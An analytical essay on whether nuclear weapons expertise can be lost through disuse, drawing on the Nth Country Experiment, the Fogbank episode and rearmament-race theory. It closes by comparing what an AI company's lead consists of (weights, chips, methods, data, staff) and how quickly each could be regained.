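Japan has plenty of plutonium but no engineers known to have built a bomb. A state that disarms has such engineers at first but loses them as they retire and die. Many people think this loss makes little difference, because nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons. One group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone". Some opponents of disarmament go further and say that disarmament is impossible because the knowledge is permanent.

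The University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged this view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that the world could lose much of the skill of making nuclear weapons. The article appears almost unchanged as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons," a 1995 paper by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, accepts that explicit knowledge, such as equations, drawings and instructions, is permanently in the public domain. But it argues that much of the work of building a nuclear weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, is hard to teach through written instructions. Beginners usually acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone experienced, and it decays when people stop practising. If every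 country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die without having trained anyone. A later government could still get the bomb, but it would have to reinvent it, because the surviving drawings would not be enough.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped for long enough that the skills faded, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". They do not discuss whether such a long pause is likely or desirable. Few people would deny that skills pass between people and fade without use, so the argument depends mainly on how much tacit knowledge building a bomb requires.

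### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. At the time, American designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, run on some of the fastest machines in the world. But the designers said that even the best programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of a weapon's actual explosive yield counted as "pretty good". They needed judgement to know when to trust the computer. One of them had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and found that he could not.

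A new recruit with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. There were never many fully trained designers. One interviewee counted about fifty good ones in the United States in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, said in 2005 that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus.

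The factories depended on judgement too. In the late 1980s they sent Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, asking whether a part with a nick or scratch could still be used. According to one account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

These witnesses had an interest in the answer. Some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and one of their better arguments was that tests trained an irreplaceable kind of judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and also point out that the designers worked on compact, highly refined warheads, in which a small change could cause failure. Larger and simpler weapons are much less sensitive to such changes. The interviews are good evidence that a state without its designers would struggle to reproduce a modern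 missile warhead, but much weaker evidence that it would struggle to build a crude bomb.

### Copying the first bomb

The Soviet bomb project suggests that explicit knowledge is not enough to build a nuclear weapon quickly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the wartime American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts how Soviet physicists then set out simply to copy the American design. They were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

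Britain's attempt to copy the American bomb took longer still and produced a significantly different design, even though several British scientists had worked on the original. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed, but its staff had to learn to use it, and by the country's defeat in 1991 they had not worked out how to make fissile material or design a weapon. Libya's crates of centrifuge parts are a more extreme example of equipment bought without the knowledge to use it.

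This history supports MacKenzie and Spinardi less strongly than it first appears to. The Soviet Union spent much of the four years creating a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Making plutonium takes tacit knowledge of its own, but the slow programme does not show that the weapon itself was hard to build. Los Alamos provides better evidence on that. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them engineers working on problems that the physicists had underestimated.

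South Africa's experience, however, suggests that a first device need not take long to build, since Armscor had a prototype within three years of starting to build its workshops. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa did so to some extent.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts had been worrying about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country would be next to build the bomb. In the spring of 1964, Livermore began a secret experiment to find out how far a small country could get without inherited skill. The aim was to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources, according to the declassified report quoted in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*.

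The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The participants could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They still needed security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment they thought of it. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

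Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took until 1967 and about three person-years, partly because the physicists chose an implosion weapon. They said they could have finished a simpler gun-type design much sooner but found implosion more challenging and thought it had more potential. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about speed. The design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told the physicists that their weapon would have exploded with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a lorry.

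These physicists had no experienced designer to teach them, so the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that learning to design a basic weapon requires one. It also supports a common reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, that the second attempt is easier than the first. The physicists thought they had an advantage over wartime Los Alamos because they knew a bomb could work and had access to a large technical literature published since 1945.

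But nobody built the weapon. The report assumed that the Nth country already had explosives plants, workshops and laboratories able to turn out five to ten weapons a year. It also assumed a plutonium industry, which would cost about $60 million to build and need several hundred staff. The exercise therefore did not test the factory skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi identified. The physicists also needed experienced designers at Livermore to confirm that their design would work. The physicists themselves considered it credible without a test, but a government without such designers would have had to trust their judgment or carry out a test that other countries might detect.

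The choice of physicists also matters. Nautilus emphasises that Livermore picked them for their ignorance of nuclear weapons. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. A former nuclear power would have no trouble finding physicists as capable, though a poor country might.

### Fogbank

A few decades later the United States forgot how to make a material used in its own warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed a fresh supply of a classified material codenamed Fogbank to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried by the navy's Trident missiles. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture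 the material". The agency had kept few records, and almost everyone with the relevant expertise had retired or left, according to the passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

The NNSA finished its first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year later than planned. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts the cost of dealing with the Fogbank problems at $69 million.

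Specialists disagree about what this episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supports arms reductions, argues that the audit revealed bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Much of the audit supports this. The NNSA knew that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks to the programme, and it had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and look into a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and disagreements over safety rules. The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned and did not develop a substitute until late. GAO thought following the plan might have avoided the delay.

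The two explanations are compatible. In its reply, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also published, the NNSA said that retirements had complicated "recreating a new capability from scratch". The agency had to relearn the process because it had lost the knowledge, and poor management is probably why the relearning delayed the warheads by a year. With better management, the agency would still have had to relearn the process, but could have done so before it needed the material.

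The agency did relearn how to make Fogbank. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reports that by May 2009 an official was saying the agency had resolved every Fogbank problem, and the NNSA described the new material as at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that people had used the loss to argue for designing new warheads, when the complex only needed to give the old material some attention. Supporters of new warheads, like the designers who opposed a test ban, had a reason to present lost knowledge as permanently lost.

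The Fogbank case shows that a nuclear power can lose the ability to make a warhead material in about twenty years and then recover it at modest cost. But the United States was relearning how to make only one material, and it still had its laboratories, a pilot plant and most of its other specialists. A disarmed state might have to restore dozens of such processes at once.

Restoring production has remained difficult. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) listed "reestablishing dormant production capabilities" among the risks to a later warhead programme. A new uranium plant in Tennessee is running six years late, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). Lost knowledge may not be the cause of that delay, but a state rebuilding its plants could face similar delays on top of having to relearn its skills.

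### How a weapons complex comes apart

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers what would happen if a whole nuclear weapons complex disappeared. He treats the complex as a social system that connects materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. This system survives only if governments keep funding it, managers keep recruiting and training staff, and suppliers keep making specialised parts.

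Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps everything it would need to start again. In strong decline, the plants are gone, the skilled people have died or scattered, and whatever remains no longer fits together. The distinction extends MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, which is mostly about the death of skilled people, because a living weapons engineer may still be of little use if their colleagues, suppliers and employer have all moved on to other work.

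The United States lost some of its ability to build nuclear weapons in the 1990s without meaning to disarm. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, officers found that nuclear work no longer helped their careers, and the laboratories struggled to attract and keep senior staff. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado all but forced the government to stop making one type of missile warhead. Officials estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government eventually reversed the decline by spending a great deal of money.

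The ability to conduct nuclear tests has been harder to preserve. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, and President Clinton required the laboratories to be able to resume them within 24 to 36 months. They kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists to call on. Yet a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was no longer used. It quoted John C. Hopkins, a former Los Alamos manager, as saying that the testing process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

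The Department of Energy was more optimistic in 2017. It planned on six to ten months for a simple test with some of the usual rules waived, but 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. The two assessments are partly about different tasks. A government that will accept a crude result needs much less of the old organisation.

A disarming state could deliberately encourage strong decline. Ritchie argues that this requires creating new institutions as well as closing old ones. His main example is American aid to the former Soviet republics in the 1990s. The United States funded civilian research by weapons scientists through centres in Moscow and Kyiv and tried to bring commercial work to Russia's closed nuclear cities. One purpose was to stop unemployed scientists from selling their skills abroad, as some South African engineers did. If a state disperses its weapons staff without finding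 them other work, they may end up helping another country's programme.

Beliefs matter because they affect recruitment. If a society came to see nuclear weapons as it now sees chemical warfare, a government that wanted them back would have to persuade scientists and voters as well as rebuild the plants. Ritchie admits that much of this is speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed. He notes that Britain's civil and military nuclear industries are closely linked, so it is hard to say how much of them Britain would have to give up before it could no longer easily recover the ability to build weapons.

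### How much time forgetting adds

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work preserve some of the relevant skills, which seriously limits their argument. A country with reactors and an ammunition industry goes on training people to handle nuclear material and explosives, whatever happens to its bomb designers. Records also help preserve the knowledge, but South Africa shredded its drawings, and the NNSA had never written down enough about Fogbank.

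Modern tools replace only part of what the old designers knew. Since nuclear testing ended, American laboratories have trained new staff with supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes their effort to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that these tools have helped the laboratories bring in a new generation, but that senior managers still say the arsenal's reliability rests on expert judgement. A state without old test results would have less to check its computer models against, and no experienced staff to recognize when the models were wrong.

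Even on MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, there is a rough limit to how long the loss of knowledge would delay a state in rebuilding nuclear weapons. They say that relearning a lost skill is not necessarily easier than learning it the first time. But the Americans first learned to build a bomb in less than four years, with no proof that one would work, and they had to make the fissile material as well. For a capable state that wants a crude weapon, forgetting probably adds a few years at most, and less if the state has kept related industries. For a reliable modern warhead, the delay could easily exceed a decade if designers take 10 years to train and a plant takes 12 to replace.

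Forgetting also does little to lengthen breakout time as long as a state keeps its plants. Suppose Marland, the imaginary state with a centrifuge plant, waits 40 years before it decides to rearm. Its weapon designers are dead, so building the weapon might take three years instead of one. But its centrifuge operators have practised every day, so they can still produce the material in two months. Other governments gain two years to act, but those years come after the uranium has left the plant, when inspectors may not know where to look. If Marland had also closed the plant, its operators' skills would have faded too, and the early, more visible part of the work would take much longer.

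The full loss of knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe also requires every country to stop building nuclear weapons. While some states still build them, a disarmed one can try to hire their retired engineers or steal from their laboratories, the way A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge technology.

Inspectors also cannot confirm that a country has lost the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, because a team large enough to preserve the essential skills could be quite small. In 2005, America's most experienced weapon designers would have fit in one bus.

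## Whether the ability to rearm makes disarmament more or less stable

If the loss of weapons expertise delays a capable state by only a few years, a world that had given up nuclear weapons would still contain many countries able to build them. Some writers think this would help keep the peace, because a country that broke the agreement would soon face other countries' weapons. Others think it would make every crisis more dangerous, because each country would fear that a rival would rearm first.

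### Deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist and disarmament campaigner, argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could deter countries from cheating on disarmament. He summarized the idea as "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation" (quoted in Ford, 2010, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*). Earlier plans for abolition had seemed to require a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. Schell thought separate countries could enforce abolition by being ready to rearm. If one secretly built an arsenal, the countries it threatened would build their own, and the cheat would end up in the same stand-off as before. A country that expected this would have no reason to cheat.

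The threat works only if other countries can carry it out quickly, so Schell did not want them to dismantle everything. Perkovich and Acton explain in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* that under his plan countries would keep fissile material, trained workers and factories ready to produce weapons within weeks, and inspectors would check that no country had started production. This is close to the opposite of irreversibility. A country that kept its stocks and plants would rank no higher than level two on the VERTIC scale.

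The idea that a shared ability to rearm could make disarmament more stable goes back to at least 1946. That year the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority, proposed spreading the authority's plants among the main powers. A few guards could not stop a host country's army from seizing the plants on its territory. But if one country did so, the others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain an advantage.

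American governments have since used a milder version of the idea to justify smaller arsenals. The Clinton administration reduced the number of deployed warheads but kept others in reserve in case threats grew. The Bush and Obama administrations planned to rely less on that reserve and more on factories able to make new warheads. Ford, who explained this policy for the Bush administration in 2007, asks whether the same logic would hold if there were no warheads at all. Unlike a government with a hundred warheads, a disarmed one has none to fall back on while it rebuilds.

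### The race to rearm

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009), an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, asks what would happen if a major war broke out in a disarmed world. He had not come across anyone who had worked through the question. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended, and in another such war everyone would already know that the weapons work.

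Schelling doubts that "having the bomb" is a yes-or-no matter. He compares it to Switzerland's army, which hardly exists on an ordinary day but could be mobilized tomorrow if the government decided today. For him, it depends on how many weapons a country could produce and how soon. He argues that every responsible government would assume its rivals were ready to rearm and would make sure it was ready too.

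Schelling concludes that if disarmed states could rearm, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war." When war looked likely, they would all start building nuclear weapons. The first to finish could bomb its enemies' nuclear plants while it built more weapons, or threaten to bomb them unless its inspectors were allowed in to search for anything dangerous. It could also attack an enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Each government would regard this as self-defence.

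Charles Glaser, an American political scientist who has argued against complete disarmament since the 1990s, adds a political objection. Governments would accept the risk of such a race only if they trusted each other enough not to expect a war. But governments on such good terms are in little danger of nuclear war, so they would gain little by disarming. Disarming might even damage their relationship, because a quarrel they could have ignored while armed might make them suspect each other of rebuilding. Glaser would stop at small, well-protected arsenals, perhaps several dozen to a couple of hundred warheads for the United States, so that no state could gain a monopoly by cheating.

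In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell complains that discussions of abolition tend to list the dangers of a disarmed world without comparing them with those of an armed one, such as further proliferation or a terrorist bomb. This is a fair point about the overall case for abolition, but it does not answer the narrower argument about crises. Schell accepts that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

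Schell and Schelling therefore agree that other countries would try to rearm, but they disagree about whether the first country to rearm would let them. The only nuclear monopoly so far gives each of them some support. The United States was the sole nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme, but the two countries were at peace. During its war with Japan, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on the country within a month of its first test. Schelling is mainly worried about war, so the attacks on Japan are the more relevant precedent.

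### How long a monopoly would last

Suppose one country starts to rebuild in secret, and its rival notices after a delay and starts at once. The same sum would apply to AI rivals that had both given up a capability:

*monopoly = detection delay + rival's rebuilding time − first mover's rebuilding time*

If the first mover needs three months to build a weapon, and its rival needs one month to detect the effort and six to build its own, the first mover is armed after three months and the rival after seven, so the monopoly lasts four months. If both need six months to build, the monopoly lasts one month.

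The rival also has some warning, which runs from the day it notices until the first mover has a weapon:

*warning = first mover's rebuilding time − detection delay*

| First mover needs | Rival needs | Rival notices after | Warning | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | No delay | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 1 month |
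| 24 months | 24 months | 1 month | 23 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months | None, because the rival finishes 2 months earlier |

Inspection shortens the rearming country's nuclear monopoly by reducing the delay before its rival detects the effort and starts rebuilding. But if the rival needs three months longer to rebuild, even immediate detection leaves a three-month monopoly. If both countries need the same time, whether six months or 24, the monopoly lasts only as long as the detection delay.

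Slower rebuilding is still safer, because it leaves more time to intervene and probably also means slower production after the first weapon. A country that made two more a month would have nine weapons by the end of a four-month monopoly, while one that needed six months for each would still have one.

Schell's argument is strongest when the rival can rebuild faster than the country that rearms first, as in the last row, because a country that expects to be overtaken has little reason to rearm first.

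In practice, governments would not know each other's rebuilding times precisely. Published estimates for Japan, for example, range from about six months to five years. If a rival might need anything from six to 24 months, the four-month monopoly could last as long as 22 months. Glaser thinks countries would have to coordinate their civil nuclear industries, and whatever remained of their weapons plants, to keep rebuilding times equal. Missile defences complicate this further, because a country with better defences would force its rival to build more weapons to pose the same threat.

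### What the sum leaves out

If a country that had hidden a few weapons revealed them, it would have a monopoly for the six months its rival needed to rebuild. Schelling points out that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator.

Governments are not sure exactly how much fissile material they have made. Steve Fetter, an American arms control specialist, estimated in 1996 that the uncertainty was likely to be about 5%. That was enough material for about 5,000 weapons for the United States and Russia, and about 100 for Britain, France or China.

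Some supporters of disarmament think this uncertainty could help, because a government considering cheating could never be sure that its rival had not hidden weapons too. Glaser replies that a government afraid of its rival would not want its safety to depend on the rival's doubts. This seems right, especially in a crisis, when the rival may be willing to take larger risks.

The calculation also assumes that the rival's plants survive. Schell wanted countries to disperse their plants once a race began, but he also wanted inspectors to visit them beforehand. Perkovich and Acton point out that the inspections would reveal where the plants were, so an enemy could destroy them first. It could do so with conventional weapons. American estimates of the time Iran would need to build a weapon rose by about six months after the strikes of June 2025. A similar delay for the rival would extend a four-month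 monopoly to ten months.

The rival or its allies could also prevent a monopoly by bombing the first mover's plants with conventional weapons before it had a nuclear weapon. Glaser accepts that governments would be more willing to use force against a cheat in a disarmed world than they are today, because a single cheat would be so dangerous. But they would have to act quickly on incomplete evidence, and might start a war over a civil nuclear project. If they waited for better evidence before starting to rebuild their own weapons, the monopoly would last longer.

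### How governments might manage the danger

Perkovich and Acton expect nuclear powers to insist on keeping some ability to rebuild, at least for a transitional period. Opposition parties would attack any government that gave up its last weapons without that ability. Weapons laboratories would probably also press to keep their staff and equipment.

One alternative is an international nuclear force, which the American analyst Roger Speed proposed in 1994. If it worked, a country that cheated would face existing nuclear weapons from the start and could not gain a monopoly. But the force could not deter a country with a veto over its use, and without vetoes each country would have to fear that others might combine against it. Perkovich and Acton think governments would hand over their weapons only if they trusted each other so much that they hardly needed the force.

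They consider it more likely that countries would keep national capabilities, and distinguish two kinds by speed. A country could turn a "virtual arsenal" into real weapons within weeks, while a "surge capability" would take months. A virtual arsenal might be better at deterring cheats and reassuring allies that would otherwise want their own bombs. But a government might start rebuilding during a crisis just to show resolve, and its adversary might then race to match it. Michael Quinlan, a British defence specialist, therefore thought that a world where a few countries kept modest arsenals would be more stable in the long run than one with only virtual arsenals.

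If countries disarm completely, a surge capability looks safer than a virtual arsenal because rearming would take longer, provided inspection is good enough for governments to use the extra time. A virtual arsenal would leave them only weeks to decide whether a rival was bluffing, making a mistake or preparing for war.

India and Pakistan offer the closest real example of virtual arsenals. In 1993 James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, said that both could assemble weapons very quickly and that this was little different from having assembled ones. Both openly armed themselves in 1998. But they had never agreed to disarm or to let inspectors check their readiness, so a negotiated arrangement might last longer.

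Perkovich and Acton recommend that nuclear powers start studying which capabilities they would tolerate in each other. They suggest that virtual arsenals might be acceptable as a temporary step. Harald Müller, whom Ford quotes, worries that the institutions running these arsenals would have an interest in making them permanent.

Governments could reduce the remaining expertise by hiring no new weapons specialists for some years before disarmament and keeping only enough staff to look after the last warheads safely. But skills would probably fade faster in some countries than in others, so rebuilding times that were equal at first could become unequal.

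### Whether latent capability deters today

No group of nuclear powers has ever disarmed together, so researchers have looked for evidence in the behaviour of countries that have latent capability now. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset on nuclear latency covering 1939 to 2012. Researchers who use it usually count a country as latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, a narrower capability than building a complete weapon. According to *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, 31 countries have been latent at some time and 13 have had nuclear weapons.

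Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether other countries target latent states less often, for fear that those states would build a bomb in response, or more often, to stop them from building one. Their results supported deterrence. But Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, using a different research design in 2017, found no evidence that latent capability deters. These studies disagree about whether there is an effect at all, so any single figure for its size would be misleading.

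Researchers also disagree about whether latent states start more conflicts themselves. *When personalism matters* (2024) attributes the inconsistent results to differences between governments. It finds that latent states under personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates the regime, are more likely to start conflicts than other latent states. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, in *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, also argue that the effect of latency depends on who is in charge. If both studies are right, an average across all latent states could hide effects in some.

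Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), is part of a growing literature that treats latent capability as strategically valuable. The main difficulty for this literature is reverse causation. A government that expects to be attacked has a reason to build an enrichment plant, so latent states might face more conflict even if their plants deterred some of it. Other countries become latent because they are rich and have large nuclear power industries. The United States has also promised to protect Japan, so a study that ignored the alliance could attribute Japan's safety to its plutonium.

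Comparing the same country before and after it became latent would remove some of these differences, but it would not account for a change in the threat that led the country to build the plant. The sample is also small. The ten countries that made their own nuclear weapons must all have been latent first, which leaves only about 21 that were latent and never built a weapon.

The dataset ends before Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. Iran's latent capability did not deter them, and they attacked partly to destroy it. The attacks give serious reason to doubt that a state can rely on latent capability against nuclear-armed opponents, but they do not directly test Schell's proposal, under which the attackers would have had no nuclear weapons either.

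## What an AI lead consists of and how fast each part could be regained

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, but it kept every weapon it had. A lead is a comparison with rivals, so it can disappear while the capability remains. The distinction between lead and capability matters more in AI, where rivals are often months rather than years behind. A company that promises to give up its AI lead may be promising what would soon have happened anyway, and it could keep everything it needs to build the next model.

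An AI capability depends on the model and on what is needed to train it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training requires compute (chips and the data centres that house them), methods, data and skilled staff, and over the longer run a supply of new chips. Each of these has a rough nuclear counterpart.

| Component | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Could outsiders verify its surrender? | What a return would need |
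|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished warhead | No, because a copy may survive | A hidden copy, or a new training run |
| Chips | Centrifuges | Mostly, if the numbers are large | New chips, or rented ones |
| Training methods | Weapon designs and enrichment techniques | No | Published research and people who remember the rest |
| Data | Natural uranium | No | Collecting or buying it again |
| Staff | Weapons specialists | They could check employment, but not memory | Hiring |
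| Chip supply | Makers of centrifuge parts | Yes, because there are few factories | A willing supplier, or years of construction |

### Losing a lead and keeping the capability

Leads in AI seem to be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, so they have no obvious reason to understate how much time an American pause would gain.

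Another measure is the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind on various tests. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates used different methods, so they do not prove that the gap shrank. Neither includes models that companies have trained but not released, so the real lead may be longer.

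Rivals six months behind might need more than six months to pass a leader that stopped, because they would have no new work of the leader's to copy. Followers read the leader's published research, and some train their models on the answers its models give, a technique called distillation.

A leader can deliberately end its lead by publishing its weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. It released the model the following month.

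Publication is therefore harder to reverse than deletion, because a company can train a similar model after deleting its weights but cannot make everybody else delete published copies. But publication permanently ends only the lead in that one model. The publisher still has the model, its chips, its staff and any methods it kept secret, and can immediately start work on a better model. To end up in Ukraine's position after 1996, an AI company would have to hand over its weights, delete its own copies and give up the means of training new models.

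### Weights that a company can copy, delete or keep

Deleting a model's weights is less final than dismantling a warhead because copies may survive. Both a trained model and a warhead are finished products, but weights are a file, as easy to copy as a drawing. Scher and colleagues describe current models as having hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

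Inspectors could not account for model weights the way the IAEA accounted for South Africa's uranium, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. They could watch a company wipe its servers and still not know whether a copy had been stolen or survived in a forgotten backup. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it could probably have it working within days.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has promised to keep its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, made in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), covers every model it has released publicly and any it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic wanted to be able to bring old models back, and mentioned users who valued particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

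When Anthropic retires a model under this policy, customers lose access but the company keeps the weights. The nearest nuclear parallel is the surplus centrifuges that Iran stored under the 2015 deal, though the IAEA sealed those and no inspector monitors Anthropic's weights. Old weights preserve little of a lead because newer models soon overtake them, but they limit what a later deletion could achieve. If Anthropic agreed to destroy its best model, it could restart from the previous one, and deleting that too would break its promise to keep old weights.

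### Chips and the factories that make them

Chips are much easier to find than weights. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify limits on training because frontier AI development requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft agreement proposes locating the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections. A developer that gave up its chips would have to buy or rent more before it could train another large model.

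The difficulty is that a smaller stock is enough to train an older model. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, the larger of the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable round figure for a leading chip of that year, the sum is:

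*5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10⁹ seconds of work for one chip, or about 58,000 days*

A thousand chips could do this in 58 days. They would draw roughly two megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres use. Inspectors who could reliably find a cluster of 100,000 chips might still miss one this small.

A chip functions more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Training does not use it up, and the same chip has both civil and dangerous uses. The civil use of chips is also a much larger business than enrichment. A company that stopped training new models but continued to serve its customers would want to keep nearly all its chips, much as Marland, the imaginary state, kept its centrifuge plant to make reactor fuel. Like Marland, the company would still have the most important equipment, and outsiders could tell what it was doing only by monitoring it.

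Monitors would have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a trained model. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a training stage where a model attempts many tasks and the training program adjusts its weights based on each attempt's score. The attempts are inference, and they can take up much of the training run.

A developer that sold its data centres could still rent someone else's. No enrichment company would knowingly sell a customer weapons-grade uranium, but cloud companies routinely rent out AI chips and cannot always tell what a customer is training.

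A developer usually cannot surrender the supply of new chips, because other companies control it. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. The A. Q. Khan network, by contrast, found several workshops able to make centrifuge parts. A government that blocked the chip supply would therefore do more lasting damage to a developer's capability than export controls did to most nuclear programmes, and a country that tried to replace the supply would need years.

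A supply ban works slowly because it leaves installed chips running. But chips, unlike plutonium, wear out, and newer ones make them uncompetitive within several years. Scher and colleagues warn that the supply bottleneck may not last, since chip production could spread to more suppliers the longer governments wait.

### Methods, data and staff

To surrender its training methods, a company would have to destroy its code and records and stop doing research. Its staff would still remember much of what they had done, and much of the rest is in published papers. Scher and colleagues propose checking a ban on research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Such checks might reveal a large secret project, but they could not show that people had forgotten anything.

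Methods also keep improving after an actor stops. A state that disarmed in 1991 would find some steps easier today, because machine tools and computers are better, but it would still need about as much fissile material for a given design. An AI developer that stopped in 2024 and returned in 2026 could match its 2024 model with far less computation, using techniques others developed in the meantime.

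Data, like natural uranium, is widely available and needs a lot of processing. A company that deleted its collection could gather much of it again from the internet or buy it. Records of how customers used its models, and problems it had paid experts to write, would take longer to replace. The comparison with uranium fails because a company can delete a data set while giving someone else a copy, and because training doesn't use the data up.

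Staff are the only part of an AI lead that a company can lose without choosing to. An AI team that dispersed would lose some tacit knowledge, as teams of weapons designers do. But weapons designers who leave a closed programme usually have nowhere to practise, while AI researchers can join a competitor and keep their skills current. A company would mainly need money to rehire them.

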